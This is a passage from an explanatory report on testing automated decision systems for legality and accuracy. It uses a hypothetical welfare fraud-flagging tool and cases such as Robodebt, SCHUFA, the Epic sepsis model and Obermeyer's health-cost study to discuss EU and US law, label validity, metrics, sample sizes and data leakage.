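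For each data field in the welfare tool, the city would list the provision that allows it to collect the information and the one that allows it to use the information to select investigations. Consent is rarely a sound basis under the GDPR when a public body has power over the person, since an applicant who needs the money can hardly refuse. The city must also have written rules on who may open an investigation, on what grounds, and what may happen to the payment in the meantime. *Bridges* suggests that leaving these points to each caseworker would be a legal defect, even if every caseworker behaved sensibly.

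### Robodebt and the wrong rule

Software can use lawful data for a lawful purpose and still apply a rule that is not in the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented example. The government compared the annual incomes people declared for tax with the fortnightly incomes they reported when claiming benefits. Where the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, officials divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as actual earnings. But under social security law, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

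Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while correctly reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the calculation shows A$13,000 of unreported income during the claim. The government then demands repayment of benefits the person was entitled to. Although the division is correct, the law did not permit officials to treat the average as proof of a debt.

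When it approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the Federal Court of Australia recorded that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of about A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in 2023 that lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had advised against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the problem, because if testers had compared the software's debts with debts that staff had calculated by averaging, the two would have matched perfectly.

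The welfare tool could learn a wrong rule from its training labels, even though it contains no averaging formula. If caseworkers had for years misread the benefit rules on irregular earnings and recorded lawful claims as serious errors, a model trained on their records would reproduce the misreading, and a test against the same records would score the misreading as correct.

### Whether a person really decides

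Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. A public body that wants to automate benefit decisions will usually need the second exception.

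A system can fall under Article 22 even if a human makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender could not explain it.

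The judgment matters to the city because its supplier also produces an output that someone else acts on. If a flag automatically froze a payment, the decision would almost certainly be solely automated and have a significant effect. If a flag only led a caseworker to read the file, Article 22 would probably not apply. Automatically opening an investigation falls between these two cases. In the SyRI case, the Dutch court considered that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, but left open whether the report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. The prudent course is to have a caseworker read each flagged file before deciding whether to investigate, and to prohibit freezing a payment based on a flag alone.

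The city can also check whether its caseworkers exercise judgement. At the tool's known precision, 300 of the 1,250 flagged applications contain a serious error. If caseworkers reported serious errors in 600 of them, the mix of applications might have changed, but more likely staff were treating the flag as evidence. The city could test this in a trial by giving caseworkers similar files, some with the flag and some without, and comparing their findings.

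### Reasons that a person can use

People can hardly use their right to contest a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading European judgment on explanations arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

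In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation meets this requirement. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

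Telling an applicant flagged by the city's tool that "our system found an elevated risk" would fail this standard. Saying "your declared rent is higher than your declared income, and without that difference we would not have selected your application" would meet it, if it were true. It would also give the applicant something to correct, such as a rent figure with an extra zero. Detailed reasons might teach dishonest applicants how to avoid a flag. That risk is a reason to limit what the city publishes about the model in general, but it hardly justifies secrecy towards a person whose payment the city has stopped.

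### Unlawful discrimination

Most legal systems distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule. Under EU law, the rule is justified only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

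If the welfare tool used ethnic origin as an input, the city would have a case of direct discrimination to answer. The tool could still discriminate without that field, because postcode or gaps in employment can partly stand in for ethnic origin. Suppose the tool flags one ethnic group more often than others, and removing postcode narrows this gap but also reduces the number of errors found. If that number fell only from 300 to 298, the city would find it hard to argue that it needs the postcode. If it fell to 200, the city would have a stronger argument, though it would still have to show that no less harmful method would do. Equality law seldom sets a threshold for how large a difference must be to count as discrimination, and the four-fifths rule used in US employment cases is only a rule of thumb.

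In the United States, President Trump's executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, although an order cannot repeal the statutes that impose it. British public bodies have a further duty, on equality, which South Wales Police also breached. The Court of Appeal ruled against the force on this ground because it had never tried to establish, through its own checks or independent ones, whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that the force could not delegate its duty.

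Checking for bias may require sensitive data that the GDPR restricts. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 changes to the AI Act, calls this conflict a "practical deadlock". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made those changes, loosened the restriction. Suppliers of high-risk systems could already use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, and organisations that use the systems now can too. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The regulation permits but does not require these organisations to check for bias.

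### What the AI Act requires and who checks it

The AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city should treat its tool as high-risk even if the tool only helps prepare a human decision. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people, and this tool processes personal data to predict something about each applicant. The supplier would be the provider, responsible for Articles 9 to 15, and the city would be the deployer, responsible for Article 27.

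| Article | Requirement | Application to the welfare tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Managing risks throughout the system's life, with testing before use | The supplier treats needless investigations as a risk to reduce |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, documented assumptions, checks for bias | The supplier justifies using past investigations as a record of errors |
| 11 and 12 | Technical documentation and automatic logs | An inspector can find out which version flagged an application |
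| 13 | Instructions stating the system's accuracy and limits | The city learns on whom the supplier tested the tool |
| 14 | Oversight by people able to understand and override the system | A caseworker can dismiss a flag |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The supplier declares accuracy figures, for which the Act sets no minimum |
| 27 | Fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use | The city names the groups affected, the likely harms and the route for complaints |

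Under the 2026 regulation, the city can refer to its data protection assessment for any part of Article 27 it already covers. The EU's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire. The city reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but does not need its approval to go ahead.

For most of the listed high-risk uses, including public benefits, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. It examines its own documentation and quality system, declares that the tool complies, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, are involved mainly with biometric systems and with AI in products such as medical devices. Suppliers of biometric systems need one unless they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, while AI in products follows the procedure in the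 law for that product. The market surveillance authority can demand the documents and order corrections, but no one independent of the supplier has to examine the welfare tool before the city starts using it. These duties will apply to such systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

### Federal and state duties in the United States

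The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Federal agencies instead follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment and complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review, though the reviewer may work for the agency that wants the system. They must then monitor the systems, train their operators, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and consult users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum does not bind cities.

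State law is less settled. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law to June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The law firm DLA Piper says in its briefing *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) that the new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, notes in its briefing *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

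The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to technology that materially influences consequential decisions in areas including jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits. Developers must give the organisations that use their technology a description of its intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those organisations must tell people that they use it. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The person affected can then ask to correct inaccurate data, though not a score or prediction, and can have the decision reviewed, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained human with authority to change it. None of these provisions requires anyone to test a system before using it.

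Colorado also requires less explanation than the Court of Justice does. The person affected can find out the name and version of the technology and the categories and sources of the data. The act gives the human reviewer access to the principal factors behind the output but does not expressly give that access to the person affected.

The act might not cover a Colorado city that uses the same welfare tool. It excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology, but it is unclear whether this means all such technology or only controls that another law requires. A flag is not itself an adverse outcome, but a frozen payment might be, because it restricts access to a benefit. The act also defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", without mentioning public bodies. The state's general anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a court hearing a discrimination claim must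 divide the fault between developer and deployer.

California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply to larger businesses and only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not cover a tool whose flags a caseworker genuinely reviews.

### Three tests of legality

Some of this evidence comes from testing the system, most directly with scenario files. A benefits lawyer writes fictional applications and notes the correct outcome of each, along with the provision that determines it. A second lawyer independently decides the same applications. If the two disagree, the law is unclear and the city needs an authoritative interpretation before anyone writes software. The files should concentrate on difficult cases, such as an income exactly at the limit, irregular earnings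 or a couple who separate halfway through a month. Testers then run the files through the whole procedure, including the steps that caseworkers carry out.

The system should pass only if it gets every file right. Getting 39 out of 40 right would be an excellent statistical result, but if the one failure is the casual worker's file, the system may be wrong about every casual worker in the city. One such file would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging. The method's weakness is that it covers only situations the lawyers thought of.

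Tracing makes up for part of that weakness. Reviewers note the provision that supports each rule in the code, then go through the statute to find the code or staff instruction that carries out each provision. This identifies rules with no evident legal basis and provisions that the system may not apply. Tracing works well for software that calculates a benefit. A trained model has no rules of this kind, so reviewers trace its inputs, the definition of a serious error behind the labels, the cut-off for a flag, and what staff may do next. For the welfare tool, somebody with legal authority must have approved the cut-off that produces 1,250 flags a year.

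The third test checks whether explanations match what drove the output. If the stated reason for a flag is the gap between rent and income, testers change the rent to close the gap, leave everything else alone and run the application again. If the flag remains, the explanation is incomplete or false. Two factors may each be enough to trigger a flag, so testers should also change them together. They should then change fields the explanation did not mention, because if changing the postcode removes the flag, the explanation did not give the applicant the whole reason. Testing the software cannot show why a caseworker decided to investigate, so caseworkers need to write down their reasons when they decide.

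### Whether these laws demand too much or too little

Some critics object to the burden of compliance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave more time. The EU's legislators conceded part of this, acknowledging in the amending regulation that late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. In Colorado, the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the day the state's act takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft of these rules goes beyond the statute and that the state has published no estimate of the cost. He asks for at least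 twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

Consumer advocates consider the same Colorado act too weak. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, objects that the act exempts many likely users of the technology and that individuals cannot sue under it. In October 2026 EPIC and two other groups asked the attorney general for stronger rules. Until 2030, if a violation can be remedied, the attorney general must also allow a first-time offender that did not knowingly break the law 60 days to fix it before suing.

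Mukundan and colleagues instead object that existing rules cover data, models and decisions but do not require an organisation to justify the inference that connects them. Their example is an employer that accurately predicts how long applicants would stay in a job, but treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects applicants for it. They propose a "validity case", in which the organisation states its exact claim, the evidence for it and the uses the evidence supports. For the welfare tool, the claim would be that this application is more likely than most to contain an error. That may justify reading the file, but not treating the applicant as dishonest.

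The AI Act would require the welfare tool's supplier to produce extensive documentation, but it sets no minimum accuracy and lets the supplier assess its own compliance. The challenges to Robodebt, SyRI, South Wales Police, SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet succeeded under social security, human rights, equality and data protection law rather than a law written specifically for AI, which supports the argument that existing law can already deal with many of these problems. But the rulings came only after the systems were in use, and by then hundreds of thousands of people in Australia had received unlawful demands. A duty to write down the legal basis for each step before launch would have taken little effort and might have prevented those demands. The AI Act would probably not have imposed that duty on Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out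 fixed rules written by people.

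## Accuracy: does the output measure the right thing, and how often is it right

An accuracy test compares a system's output with recorded answers and counts the matches. The count is useful only if the recorded answers describe what the organisation wants to know. Validity, meaning whether the output measures what its users think it measures, therefore needs to be checked before the accuracy rate.

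### Health cost in place of health need

The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Many hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more.

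The algorithm predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, averaging $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. But it failed as a measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, possibly because they had more trouble reaching care or less trust in it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their needs, even though race was not an input. In a simulated algorithm without this gap in health, the Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

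They then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
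| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than five percentage points in how much cost or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one model to another. A developer comparing the usual performance figures would have had little reason to prefer one label to another. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on 3.7 million patients. With a new label that combined cost and health, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over White patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

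The welfare tool's label marks any serious error in a claim, whether accidental or deliberate. If the council wants to recover money, an overpayment of €2,000 a month should count for more than one of €100, but this label treats them alike. If it wants to find fraud, the label is wrong because it includes honest mistakes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as a stand-in for fraud, which is hard to establish because it depends on intent.

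The city could copy the hospital experiment by having the supplier train three versions of the tool: one on serious errors, one on the amount overpaid and one on errors that survived an appeal. The city would then compare whom each version flags. The choice of label matters little if the lists largely agree, but if they differ, the council has to choose a label and give its reasons.

### Predicting what a score should not predict

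Coston proposes a statistical test for a related fault. Psychologists expect a questionnaire about depression to measure depression better than it measures anxiety, a property they call discriminant validity. The test applies the same idea to algorithms. An analyst names at least one permissible outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the real target, and an impermissible one, such as race, and then follows four steps:

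1. Set some data aside and use them to convert the score into a separate set of probabilities for each outcome.
2. On the remaining data, measure how far each person's probabilities were from the truth. This distance is the loss.
3. Compare the losses. If there are several permissible outcomes, rank the losses for each person and check whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than random shuffling would explain.
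4. Pass the algorithm only if it predicts the permissible outcomes better. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston applied this test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, because its output predicted race better than any of the three permissible outcomes for 91% of the students. A version designed to hide race also failed.

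However, the 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students in these data are White. Random scores, once converted into probabilities, would give every student about a 93% chance of being White, which would be nearly right for 93% of them. For first-year grades, which split the students in half, random scores could do no better than 50%. Race would seem easier to predict than grades even though the scores contained no information. Rankings avoid this problem. If an analyst picks one White and one non-White student at random, the model scores the White student higher 89% of the time. If one student has above-median grades and the other has below-median grades, the model ranks them correctly only 63% of the time. These rankings justify the concern about race and are better evidence for it than the test.

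For the welfare tool, the distortion would be the opposite. Only 5% of applications contain a serious error, so a useless score could give every application a 5% probability and be nearly right for 95% of them. It would appear to predict errors better than it predicts, say, a disability that 30% of applicants have, and it would pass. The city should compare each loss with that of a forecast based only on how common the outcome is, or compare rankings.

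Coston also examined COMPAS, a score used in Florida to predict reoffending. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25 or being Black. The result for race narrowly missed the pass mark, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. Coston had halved the usual limit of 0.05 because testing two characteristics raises the chance of a false pass. The same correction should apply when a supplier submits several versions of a tool.

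### A case for each claim

Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case" that covers more than a single statistical test can. They distinguish three kinds of validity. Construct validity means that the output has the meaning its users give it. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, rather than reflecting a shortcut or a hidden common cause. External validity means that the evidence carries over to the people and procedures for which the organisation will use the system.

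Software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina has a strong case for construct validity. The disease causes visible damage, and specialists can grade the photographs, so both the images and the labels are clearly connected to the condition. This supports the claim that the software detects the disease, but it doesn't yet show that a particular clinic should let it decide whom to refer.

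The organisation records the claim, its evidence and the permitted uses. It also records what the data and labels measure, what could undermine the inference, why the evidence applies locally, who responds to challenges and which changes require new evidence. An assessor then reaches one of four findings.

| Finding | Response | Example for the welfare tool |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "A flagged applicant is dishonest" |
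| The claim is meaningful but lacks evidence | Collect more, narrow the use or hold off | "The tool finds more than half of serious errors", after a small test |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it | Choosing which new applications a caseworker reads |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | Most flags turn out to reflect a misread income field |

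Mukundan and colleagues set no universal accuracy threshold, because the evidence needed depends on the claim and on the harm that errors would do. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether validity cases lead to better decisions, and that completing the template does not in itself provide assurance. The proposal's most useful feature is that it separates claims that a single accuracy figure tends to blur. The supplier can provide evidence of what the tool does in general, but only the city can show that the evidence holds for its own applicants and caseworkers.

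### Choosing a measure

Once the city has a defensible label, it can count how often the tool is right. The most familiar measure is overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct. The tool is right about 300 applications that it flags and 8,550 that it does not, or 88.5% of the 10,000. A tool that flagged no applications would find none of the 500 with a serious error, but its accuracy would be 95% because it would be right about the other 9,500.

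This happens because errors are rare and overall accuracy treats a missed error and a needless investigation as equally bad. Other measures are better suited to some decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists whose survey of faulty evaluations is discussed later in this section, say that relying on overall accuracy when errors are rare is a common mistake in research.

| Measure | Definition | Welfare tool | Decision it suits |
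|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Share of all outputs that are correct | 88.5% | Sorting cases into groups of similar size, where either mistake costs about the same |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system flags | 60% | Screening, where a missed case does harm |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 24% | Committing staff time, or burdening people, because of a flag |
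| AUC | Chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case | 0.75 from the flags alone | Comparing models before anyone has set a cut-off |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Requires probabilities as well as flags | Weighing the expected gain of an action against its cost |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every true case scores higher than every non-case. If the city has only the tool's flags and counts ties as half, the AUC is the average of the sensitivity (60%) and the share of error-free applications left unflagged (90%), which is 0.75. By the same calculation, the caseworkers' AUC is about 0.70.

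AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing models but weak grounds for deploying one. The city can investigate 1,250 applications a year, so how well the tool ranks applications at the bottom of the list doesn't matter. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of hospital prediction tools, recommends supplementing AUC with sensitivity and precision at the alert threshold staff would use.

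A tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often errors actually occur. If it gives 400 applications a 30% chance of containing a serious error, about 120 of them should contain one. Testers check this by grouping applications into bands by predicted probability and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share that contained serious errors. A tool can rank applications perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every probability changes the calibration but leaves the order and the AUC unchanged.

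Poor calibration does no harm if the city investigates the 1,250 highest-ranked applications, but it matters if the city investigates whenever the expected recovery exceeds the cost. If an investigation costs €200 and an error is worth €1,000 on average, the city should investigate applications with a probability of error above 20%. If the tool's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, the city will investigate applications with a true probability of 10% and lose an average of €100 on each. Calibration also depends on the label. The American health algorithm was well calibrated across races for cost but badly calibrated for health.

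NIST advises organisations to record how they chose their measures and which others they considered. This record would make it harder for a city to switch quietly to overall accuracy after a disappointing result.

### How many errors a test needs

The city requires the tool's sensitivity to exceed 50% with 95% confidence. Suppose the tool flags 30 of the 50 applications with serious errors in its test sample. The observed sensitivity is 60%, but a different sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

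The Wilson interval, a standard method, includes every possible true sensitivity p that is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed sensitivity, where n is the number of applications with errors in the sample. For p = 50% and n = 50, that distance is 13.9 percentage points. The observed 60% is 10 points away, so the interval, which runs from about 46% to 72%, includes 50%, and the tool fails the city's threshold.

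If the tool catches 120 of 200 errors, the observed sensitivity is again 60%, but the permitted distance shrinks to 6.9 points. The interval now runs from about 53% to 67%, which excludes 50%, so the tool passes.

Failing the smaller test does not show that the tool is poor. A tool that finds only half of all errors would catch 30 or more out of 50 about one time in ten, which is too often for the city to rule out that its tool is no better. But a tool that finds 60% of all errors would pass a test with 50 errors only about one time in three. It would pass a test with 200 errors about four times in five.

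The random sample of 1,000 applications suggested earlier would contain only about 50 serious errors. To find 200, the city would need to examine about 4,000 applications. It should decide before the test whether to examine that many or accept a lower level of confidence.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It does not widen if caseworkers labelled files wrongly or if the sample comes from a year with different benefit rules. It also assumes that the test was fair, which is not true of many tests.

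### Leakage between training and test data

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define data leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how the data was collected, sampled or prepared. The relationship is absent from the cases the model will be used on, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. They describe eight kinds of leakage.

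| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A developer reports results on the same files used for training |
| Preparing both sets together | A developer fills in missing incomes using averages that include the test files |
| Choosing inputs on both sets | A developer keeps the fields that work best across all files, including the test files |
| Duplicates | The same application appears in both sets |
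| Inputs that give away the answer | A model uses blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure |
| Test data older than training data | A model trained on 2025 files predicts outcomes from 2023 |
| Related records in both sets | Images of the same patient appear in both sets |
| An unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

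Leakage is common. The journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, a running list on the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts do not show how common leakage is overall, because they come from reviews looking for errors. They are more likely too low than too high, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

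Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code and data for one subject, the prediction of civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with wrongly filled-in values, and one had used inputs that were close stand-ins for civil war itself. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

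The city therefore cannot rule out leakage by reading the supplier's test report, however thorough it is. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", in which the developer argues, for each kind of leakage, why it does not affect the results. This makes the developer think through each problem. But welfare files are usually confidential, and *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, a brain-imaging paper, notes that outsiders may be unable to verify the sheet when the data are confidential.

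The same paper recommends a "lockbox", a part of the data that nobody uses until a final evaluation. If the city holds the lockbox, it doesn't have to take the supplier's word for the tool's accuracy. But it can use each lockbox only once. If the tool fails and the supplier learns which applications it got wrong, then submits an improved version, the test files have in effect become training files, and the city needs new ones.

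### Testing at a new site: the Epic sepsis model

Even without leakage, a test measures a model's accuracy only in the place its data came from. External validation means testing the finished model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. The results can be very different, as they were for the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, many without testing it themselves.

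In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially below the figure its developer had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Together, these figures imply that only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

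The label is part of the explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Another likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Results varied widely in later external validations, with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83 (strong), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

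Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The study defined sepsis by clinical criteria and, to compare the sites, set each one's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of cases.

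| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis, after exclusions | AUC | Cut-off needed for 60% sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but the differences between sites are still large. If Michigan copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon because sepsis is much rarer there, so false alarms make up a larger share of its alerts. The welfare tool's precision would likewise fall from 24% to 11% in a city where only 2% of applications contained a serious error, if its sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same.

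At each site, the 95% interval for AUC was about 0.01 to 0.02 wide, but AUC differed by 0.1 between the best and worst sites. A very large test at one site can therefore measure performance there precisely and still be a poor predictor of performance at another.

The results also depend on what the researchers counted. The table counts each hospital visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision fell to between 2% and 4%. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against using those scores. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

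The study only partly avoided the selective-labels problem. Its definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so it missed patients whom nobody treated. The model was also already sending alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that then counted as confirmation. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded sepsis rate after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

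Evidence of this sort reaches users slowly. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first, four years after the study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. An organisation that buys a system should therefore test it on its own cases, with its own cut-off, before depending on it.

### Scoring generated text

The summaries, letters and advice that language models write are harder to test than a flag, which is either right or wrong, because they can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. If the welfare tool's supplier adds a language model that summarises each flagged file for the caseworker, there is no single correct summary to compare its output with.

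Testers can measure the accuracy of summaries with two counts. For the first, they split each summary into separate statements and count how many the file supports. The supported share is similar to precision. For the second, they list the facts a caseworker needs, before seeing any summaries, and later count how many of those facts appear. This share is similar to sensitivity. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Williams and colleagues of summaries that GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote of 100 emergency-department visits. Of these summaries, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. Newer models may do better, but testers still can't treat a summary's fluency as evidence that it is complete.

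Some mistakes change the status of a fact. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy" in the summary. In a welfare file, "has not yet sent a payslip" could become "refused to send a payslip". The scoring guide should list such changes as serious errors and give them more weight than a wrong date that affects nothing.

Human graders also need checking, which can be done by having two caseworkers grade the same summaries independently. Their simple agreement rate is misleading when most summaries are sound, because two graders who each passed 90% of summaries at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two graders each pass 90% of summaries and agree on 91% of them, kappa is (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5, which is only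 moderate, so the scoring guide probably needs clearer rules.

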